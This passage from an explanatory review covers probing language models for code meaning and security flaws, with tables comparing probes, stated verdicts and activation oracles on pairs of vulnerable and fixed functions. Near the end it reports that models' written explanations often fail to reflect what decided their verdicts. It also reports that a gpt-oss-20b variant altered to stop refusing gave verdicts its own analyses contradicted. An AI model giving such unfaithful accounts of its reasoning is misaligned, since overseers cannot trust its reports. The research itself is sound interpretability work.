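| Whether developers find the code readable | 22% to 25% |

The 4.6% error rate is much lower than those of variable misuse detectors, partly because the probe is given the variable to classify. The bugs were also random swaps, which are easier to detect than real bugs.

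The fairly high scores in the last two rows mean little, because a classifier that only counts words did almost as well on both, and so did BERT, a model pre-trained on ordinary text. The contest solutions all address the same problem, and the correct and incorrect ones look much alike, so a model has to work out what the code does to tell them apart. Troshin and Chirkova conclude that these models capture the syntax of code but only a limited part of its meaning.

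They also fine-tuned the PLBART model on five tasks and probed it again. It lost almost no information after training on Python-to-Java translation, which requires attention to the whole program. It lost the most after training on yes-or-no tasks, including defect prediction. They suggest that yes-or-no tasks may lead a model to rely on spurious features. This fits the evidence on vulnerability detectors, though a model can also discard information simply because the new task doesn't need it.

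### Probing for vulnerabilities

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk used probes to find out whether language models' poor results on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions come from a lack of information. They averaged the activations over each function and trained a linear probe to separate vulnerable from fixed versions, always testing it on projects that it hadn't trained on. The probe got a pair right if it gave the vulnerable version the higher score. They scored three other methods in the same way:

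- **Stated verdict:** the model's written answer, with ties counting as half right.
- **Probability of "yes":** how likely the model is to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if the function is vulnerable.
- **Activation oracle:** an add-on to a language model that answers questions about activations in words.

These are the shares of 1,000 pairs that each method ranked correctly:

| Model | Stated verdict | Probability of "yes" | Activation oracle | Probe |
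|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The relative ease of ranking, compared with classifying each version, can't explain the gap in the table. A model could score the fixed version as slightly safer and still label both versions vulnerable, but the probability of "yes" would also reflect such small differences, and it too was close to chance.

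However, the probe's success may have little to do with security. The fixed version was usually longer, so always choosing the shorter version as the vulnerable one would beat every probe in the table. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked at the 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe ranked 78% of these pairs correctly. A baseline that weighs how often each token occurs in a function against how common it is elsewhere ranked 64% correctly. The activations evidently contain information beyond length and word frequency.

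On the 125 pairs where the fix made the function shorter, the median probe ranked 55% correctly, close to chance. The probe had learned to recognize code that fixes typically add, such as a new check. It would probably rank the pair correctly if a programmer fixed `copy_first` by adding `if (n > size) return;`, but it would do about as well as chance if the fix deleted a dangerous line.

Some of this weakness may come from how Cichoń and Dmitruk trained the probe. They used all the pairs, in most of which the fix adds code, and did not train a probe on only the pairs of equal length. They also didn't probe a network with random parameters, which would show how much a probe could learn without the model's training.

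Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose that for each function, a layer holds a number a that is high if the function copies memory and a number b that is high if a length check is missing. If the model bases its verdict only on a, it flags `copy_first` both before and after the fix, even though a probe that uses b separates the two versions every time.

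To find out whether b affects the verdict, researchers have to change it inside the running network. Doing this to activations that indicate whether a statement is true has changed models' answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not try it on vulnerabilities, so their result shows that the models' activations hold a signal related to the fix, but not that better instructions would make the models use it.

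### The reasons a language model gives

A general language model can also explain its verdict in words. The explanation is easier to follow and believe than a list of tokens, but it may be wrong, and even a correct explanation may not reflect what led to the verdict.

Researchers have mostly studied correctness. In 2024, Ullah and colleagues published SecLLMHolmes, a small set of hand-picked pairs, and wrote in their paper's title that language models "cannot reliably identify and reason about security vulnerabilities (yet?)". Later work has found both progress and continuing errors. In Sun and Meng's tests on Python functions, for example, many correct flags came with flawed explanations.

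Grading the explanation also changes how models compare. When only verdicts count, large commercial models are within about four to six points of much smaller ones on two sets of pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk cite. On another set, OpenVul, a second language model also judged the explanation, and Qwen3-4B got 7.5% of the pairs right while DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22.5%. A likely reason for the wider gap is that a weak model can guess a verdict but can rarely guess the cause of a flaw.

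To check whether explanations agree with verdicts, Cichoń and Dmitruk had three language models read the full answers and decide what each one concluded. For the typical tested model, their readings matched the verdict line in 97% to nearly 100% of answers. One exception was a version of gpt-oss-20b that had been altered to stop it refusing requests. It wrote "vulnerable" for both versions of the code in 99% of pairs, but the three reading models agreed with its verdict line only about 65% of the time, because its analyses often concluded that the code was safe.

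Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the verdict. The prompt told the models to give the verdict first and justify it afterwards, so a model could settle on "vulnerable" and then write whatever supports it. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text can still leave out what determined the answer.

Fixing the code tests a model's stated reason more directly. If a model flags `copy_first` because nothing checks `n`, it should clear the function once a programmer adds the check. If it still flags the function, either the missing check didn't decide the first verdict or the model has found another problem. In the paired tests, language models tended to give both versions the same answer, which suggests that many of their stated reasons did not decide their verdicts. Proving this would require checking, for each pair, whether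 the fix removed the problem the model named.
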